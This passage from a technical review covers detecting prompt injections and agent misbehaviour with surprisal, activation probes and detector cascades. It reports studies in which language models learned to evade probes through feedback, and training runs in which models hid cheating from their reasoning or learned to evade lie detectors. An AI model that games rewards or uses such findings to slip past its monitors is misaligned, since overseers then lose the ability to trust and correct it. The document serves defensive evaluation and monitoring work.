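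Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested deliberate evasion in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*. Their target was a probe for high-stakes conversations, built with the method of McKenzie and colleagues, that had a mean AUROC of 0.91 on ordinary test data. Language models wrote conversations meant to fool the probe. The models had no access to its activations or weights, but received feedback after each batch. The table shows how often they succeeded.

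| Model writing the conversations | Misses, first batch | Misses, later batches | False alarms, first batch | False alarms, later batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% | 20% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 7% |

"Later batches" means the second half of the rounds. The figures are shares of conversations written to cause errors, so they don't predict error rates on normal traffic. Another language model labeled which conversations were truly high-stakes, and Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its labels.

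For GPT-5, most of the difference came from feedback. A service that immediately blocks a message gives its users similar feedback, even if it never shows them a score. An outsider whose web page an agent reads once would learn much less.

The errors were also systematic. For example, a second probe, built the same way on the smaller model Qwen3-8B, flagged a question about buying a 99-cent set of brushes for a drawing app because the licence contained threatening legal language. The misses followed recurring patterns, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it until the operator adds such cases to the training data.

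Attacks can also escape a probe without being designed to. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five detectors that read a model's internals on 2,000 injections for each of two open models. None of the attacks were tuned against the detectors, though the researchers had strengthened some of them using only whether the target model obeyed. The table shows how well three of the detectors separated successful attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts, and failed attacks from the same prompts.

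| Detector (AUROC) | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield, a linear probe trained to detect prompt injections, did worst on the attacks that matter most. One possible reason is that blatant injections are easy for both the probe and the model to recognize, so the model resists them. An attacker who just keeps whatever works on the model could then end up with attacks that PIShield tends to miss.

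Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. A successful injection has to redirect the model, which may explain why this detector did better on successful attacks. That is a reason to prefer signals close to the agent's decision, but no attacker in the study tried to evade Attention Tracker. Strengthened attacks were also a minority of the successful ones, at 53 of 800 on Qwen and 234 of 569 on Gemma.

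An injection probe can also learn from its training data to rely on a text's position or length. An attack that lacks those features can then go undetected, even if the attacker doesn't know the probe exists. Across six open models in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms on conversations without an injection from 41–80% to 4–27%. With thresholds set on normal traffic, the median share of successful attacks caught rose from 91% to 95%. These results are for applications the probes had seen in training; in new applications, detection depended on the model and on how the threshold was set.

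An attacker with full access can target a probe directly. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B caught every plain injection at a false positive rate of 5%, but it caught only 47.5% of the injections that were adapted to evade it. A separate text classifier caught 62.5% of the plain injections and 60% of the same adapted ones. An attack that evades one detector may therefore not evade another, although an attacker who knew about both could adapt to both.

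The misuse probes for Gemini, a commercial model, have the same weakness. Kramár and colleagues, who built them, state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

No evaluation from 2026 appears to have tested surprisal and a probe on the same transcripts against attacks adapted to each. The evidence suggests evading a probe takes more access or feedback than evading a perplexity filter, but it doesn't show how much more.

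### When training rewards a good score

In reinforcement learning, a common objective rewards some outputs while penalizing the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula depends only on the reward, so undetected bad behaviour gains as much from passing a monitor as good behaviour does.

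Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of its runs, and a monitor flags 90% of these shortcuts and nothing else. Training gives a reward of 1 for each run that passes, with $\beta = 0.5$. The last column of the table adds a reward of 1 for taking a shortcut, which might happen if shortcuts help the model pass its tests.

| | Before training | Reward for passing the monitor | Shortcuts also earn a reward |
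|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 90% | 97.6% | 84.6% |
| Shortcut, flagged | 9% | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| Shortcut, missed | 1% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Share of shortcuts missed | 10% | 45% | 45% |

When the model is rewarded only for passing, it improves, but the monitor misses almost half of the remaining shortcuts. When shortcuts also earn reward, the monitor raises slightly fewer alarms even though shortcuts become more common.

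Google observed something similar in a training run where the model's written reasoning could affect its reward. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

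In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The evidence comes from one small training run, separate from any production model, and concerns reasoning text, not surprisal or activations. The same argument applies to any signal that affects the reward, so a signal used for monitoring should not be used in training.

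Research on confidence as a reward gives more direct evidence about entropy. With $\beta = 1$ in the formula above, rewarding each token's original log-probability changes the probabilities in the same way as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. In the earlier departure-time example, entropy would fall from 1.21 to 0.82 nats, although the model would still have no information about when the flight leaves.

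In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using five such rewards, without supplying correct answers. Accuracy rose and then fell under nearly all settings. Rewards for low mean entropy or low mean surprisal led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to answers that were too short. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps, although training on small datasets avoided the collapse. A monitor looking for high entropy would have become less useful as the answers got worse.

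Training can also weaken the entropy signal when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), a model was rewarded only for correct final answers. Entropy at important tokens fell throughout training, but it fell faster in wrong answers and ended up lower there than in correct ones. A rule that treats high entropy as a sign of error would then tend to flag correct answers instead of wrong ones.

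Probes can drift too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compared probes kept unchanged through reinforcement learning with probes refitted afterwards. In the six runs where the model's measured honesty ended at zero, the unchanged probes were 51% to 69% accurate, while the refitted ones were about 98% accurate. The unchanged probes still had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, so they ranked cases well but had the wrong threshold. For example, if training raised the scores of all harmless cases above the old threshold, the probe would flag everything, even if bad cases still scored higher. Refitting or recalibrating can fix this drift but requires new labelled cases.

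*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that when a lie detector helps label the training data, a model can learn either to be honest or to evade the detector. The paper recommends a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method that limits exploration, and a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted, honest model. It also recommends a monitor that plays no part in the labelling.

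Keeping that monitor separate from training takes care, because its score can influence training without being part of the reward. If an operator removes every flagged run from the next model's training data, the only bad runs left are ones the monitor missed. Choosing the model version that triggers the fewest alarms has a similar effect, because that version may either behave well or misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect.

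## Using surprisal to decide what gets a closer look

In a cascade, a detector that takes little compute scores every run, and a second stage that takes more compute or time examines only the flagged runs. The second stage can be a probe, a text monitor or a person. Surprisal suits the first stage better than it suits most other uses, because a false alarm there triggers one extra check instead of blocking a task.

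### How the two stages combine

If the first stage forwards 90% of attacks to the second stage, which catches 85% of those, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of attacks. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%, because the other 10% never reach it.

The 85% applies to the attacks that reach the second stage. If the second stage would instead catch 85% of all attacks on its own, the cascade could catch from 75% to 85%. It reaches 85% only if the second stage would have missed every attack that the first stage drops.

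A cascade also reduces false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks, and the first stage flags nine of them along with 20% of the harmless runs. The second stage then receives about 2,000 harmless runs. If it flags 1% of those, it raises about 20 false alarms, compared with 100 if it examined every run. The real number may be higher, since the two stages may tend to flag the same harmless runs.

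If the first stage costs $c_1$ per run, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $p$ of runs goes on to the second stage, the average cost per run is $c_1 + p\,c_2$. When the first stage is nearly free, the average cost depends almost entirely on $p$.

### Entropy as a gate for LLaMA Guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online, their running sum of entropy, as a way to choose which prompts to send to two versions of LLaMA Guard. LLaMA Guard classified only the prompts whose CPD Online score passed a threshold, and the rest counted as harmless. The test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks with an adversarial suffix.

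At the threshold with the best F1, the gate saved 22.3% of calls to version 1 and 16.7% of calls to version 2. The researchers also report the largest saving among thresholds whose F1 matches the best when both are rounded to two decimals. The table uses this looser criterion for all three gates.

| | LLaMA Guard 1 | LLaMA Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught without a gate | 85% | 67% |
| Attacks caught with CPD Online | 82% | 65% |
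| Alarms that are real, without a gate | 77% | 81% |
| Alarms that are real, with CPD Online | 81% | 81% |
| Calls saved by CPD Online | 42.2% | 33.8% |
| Calls saved by the best surprisal window | 18.2% | 13.5% |
| Calls saved by whole-prompt perplexity | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |

For version 1, the gate lets through roughly 20 more attacks but removes roughly 45 false alarms, so F1 rises slightly. An operator who cares more about missed attacks than about false alarms would consider this a worse result.

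Even at the looser criterion, 58% of prompts go to version 1 and 66% to version 2. A perfect gate would forward only 4.2%. CPD Online forwards so many because a gate has to keep nearly all the attacks, and a large share of harmless prompts score as high as the lowest-scoring attacks. A stricter gate would avoid about 79% of guard calls at the rates from the researchers' smaller test with similar harmless prompts (84% of attacks caught, 18% of harmless prompts flagged). But if the two detectors' misses were independent, version 1 would then catch about 71% of attacks instead of 85%.

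The gate is still much better than chance. Forwarding 58% of prompts at random would keep about 58% of the attacks that version 1 can catch, while CPD Online kept about 96%. But both of its thresholds came from a sweep over the test stream, so thresholds fixed in advance might do somewhat worse.

These results depend on the choice of harmless prompts, which had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. That makes perplexity almost useless as a gate. On everyday traffic that is easier to predict, a perplexity gate would probably save more calls, but CPD Online could save fewer, because it had flagged more harmless prompts when their perplexity matched that of the attacks.

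Every attack in the stream also had a machine-made suffix, the kind CPD Online targets. Suppose instead that people wrote half of the attacks, and that these had the same entropy as ordinary prompts. The gate would forward only about 56% of the human-written attacks, the same share as for harmless prompts. If version 1 caught 85% of the attacks it received, the cascade would catch about 48% of the human-written ones and 65% overall. Without the gate, every attack would reach LLaMA Guard, which could detect it from its meaning.

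### Cascades that start with a probe

The first stage of a cascade can account for most of its compute, as it did in an Anthropic jailbreak defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a cascade from two text classifiers that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. By the formula above, the cascade used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of a full check, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

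They then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which adds almost no compute. The new cascade sent about 5.5% of traffic onward, so its average compute was about 0.055 of a full check. This matches the eightfold reduction they report.

For exchanges it passes on, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45. This helps because the two make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

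Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of requests. In about 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, testers found one method that got harmful detail on more than five of the eight target questions. Nobody knows how many attacks the shadow traffic contained, so we can't tell from the 0.05% how many the system missed.

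For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues used a probe with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a language model decides the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of prompts, this cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. In another comparison, the error was lower than with Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Surprisal is poorly suited to the upper threshold because a table of airport codes can score as high as an attack.

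McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a text monitor and averaged the two scores. When one monitor with 8 billion parameters read only the least certain 40% of cases, it and the probe together did as well as the monitor did alone on all of them. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median was a sensible place to look for uncertain cases. If only 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks, the median run is ordinary and harmless, so an operator should forward the runs with the highest scores instead.

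Probes have also been used to detect sabotage, for which surprisal has no track record. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), sabotage probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, and they cost far less to run. False positives may still be a problem in deployment, which is a reason to add a second stage that checks what the probes flag.

These probe cascades sent a far smaller share of traffic onward than CPD Online did, though the prompts and attacks were too different for a fair comparison. Probes also take less compute than surprisal for text the agent reads, so using surprisal to decide when to run a probe would save no compute. Surprisal makes sense as the only first stage when a team can get token probabilities but lacks activations or labelled attacks.

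### When surprisal adds something to a probe

A model computes its next-token probabilities from its last layer's activations, so much of what surprisal measures is already available to a probe. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that adding a text's log-probability to a probe for grammatical sentences provided little extra signal, and that a simple regression could recover much of the log-probability from the activations. Detecting prompt injection is very different from judging grammar, but given this result, anyone who wants to run both a probe and surprisal should show that surprisal adds useful signal.

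Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read. An ideal reader with the same text would therefore learn nothing from them, or from surprisal. Real text monitors are not ideal readers, so activations and surprisal can both still help them.

Surprisal is most likely to catch attacks the probe misses where the probe's training data has gaps. For example, a probe trained on injected instructions in plain English may miss an encoded string, which surprisal can flag without labeled examples. Suppose a probe catches 80 of 100 staged attacks and surprisal catches 30. Surprisal adds only two detections if the probe also caught 28 of those 30, but it adds 15 if the probe caught only 15 of them.

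A comparison of the probe alone with the probe plus surprisal has to hold the total false alarm rate constant, because a second detector adds false alarms. If the two together may flag only 1% of harmless runs, the probe needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone, so adding surprisal may reduce the number of attacks caught. A team that keeps both should apply them to every run and send a run to the second stage if either one flags it. If surprisal were used as a filter before the probe, the probe would never check the attacks that surprisal missed.

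### A test plan before adoption

A team can find out whether surprisal is worth using with its own agent before it acts on a single alarm.

1. Set a daily budget for false alarms. With 10,000 runs a day and reviewers who can read 20 false alarms, the team can afford a false positive rate of 0.2% per run. If a text monitor reads the flagged runs first and the team can pay for 1,000 extra calls, it can afford 10%. The rate has to apply to whole runs, not to single steps or tokens.

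2. Record scores in shadow mode on harmless transcripts from the team's own agent. Use some tasks to set the threshold and different tasks to check it. For a rate of 0.2%, setting it takes at least 1,497 independent harmless runs at 95% confidence.

3. Stage attacks and failures in the same harness, and report each target separately: suffixes, injected instructions, invented facts and failed runs. Do the same for each harness, because the link between entropy and error can reverse from one to another. Report the share caught at the chosen threshold as well as the AUROC.

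4. Compare surprisal with trivial rules that flag the same number of runs. Good candidates are a random choice, the number of steps so far, and whether the agent has opened outside text.

5. Send a small random sample of unflagged runs to the second stage. Otherwise, nobody will learn what the first stage misses.

6. Repeat the calibration after every change of model, system prompt or harness.

Gao shows why the second and third steps matter, using activation probes on prompt injections in AgentDojo. Thresholds meant to keep false alarm rates at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. For the probe at 18.7%, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 0.2% of the time. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 successful attacks at the 5% threshold. At that threshold, a detector based on the visible text raised false alarms in 2.7% of all harmless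 cases but 14% of those involving Slack, so reporting only the overall rate would have hidden the burden on Slack users. These tests used one 7-billion-parameter model and few attacks, so they don't show how often probes fail in general.

Run length can be a misleading baseline for predicting failure. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), three simple measures of length beat the best activation probe by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC when the test pooled all tasks. Among runs of the same task by the same model, length scored 0.50, no better than guessing, so its pooled score came from identifying hard tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the link between length and failure in coding agents reverses depending on whether the comparison holds the agent or the task fixed. A team should therefore run each task several times and compare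 those runs.

Early-warning tests should score runs after a fixed number of steps or tokens. Scoring them at the halfway point leaks their final length, which isn't known while a run is in progress. Li and colleagues measured progress as a share of the finished run, so their early results, though already weak, may be slightly inflated.

The random sample in the fifth step mainly catches common failures. If the first stage misses one attack a day and reviewers check 1% of unflagged runs, they will find a missed attack about once every 100 days, so staged attacks remain the practical way to measure rare misses.

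After a model update, a change in the daily alarm count can quickly show that the threshold is out of date. If a team normally gets 20 false alarms a day and they are independent, the count typically varies by about 4 or 5 by chance. A jump to 40 or a drop to 5 is therefore a clear sign of a problem. The drop may mean that the detector is now missing attacks.

### Where false alarms are cheap and where they are not

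Choosing runs for human review is the easiest use of surprisal to justify. A team that can read 100 transcripts a day might pick 50 by surprisal and 50 at random. If surprisal is useless, the team will waste half of its reviewing time, and it will find this out by comparing the two halves.

Surprisal can also help a reviewer find the suspicious passage after another detector has flagged the run. In a transcript of 50,000 tokens, the ten most surprising stretches of 50 tokens make up 1% of the text. The reviewer can read these first and go on to the rest if they are harmless. If the agent may have copied an attacker's string, the stretches with the lowest entropy are a better place to start.

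Errors also matter less in offline search, because no user is waiting and there is no action to undo. If a team discovers that a web page contained a jumbled suffix, it can rank months of stored tool results by surprisal and look for similar strings. Finding a fluent injection requires a text search instead.

False alarms matter more when a detector blocks actions automatically, because each one interrupts someone's work. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither their probes nor most of their text monitors could be used alone where false positives directly affect users, even though those detectors had been trained or given a description of the task. Alshaalan and Rodrigues likewise advise against basing a decision on CPD Online alone, and recommend pairing it with a classifier that evaluates meaning.

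A harness can instead hold a risky action until the second stage has checked it. LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt in the gating experiment, which is a short wait before a payment. Payments, deletions and messages to new recipients should all get this check regardless of their surprisal, because an ordinary-looking transfer to an attacker's account can have low surprisal.
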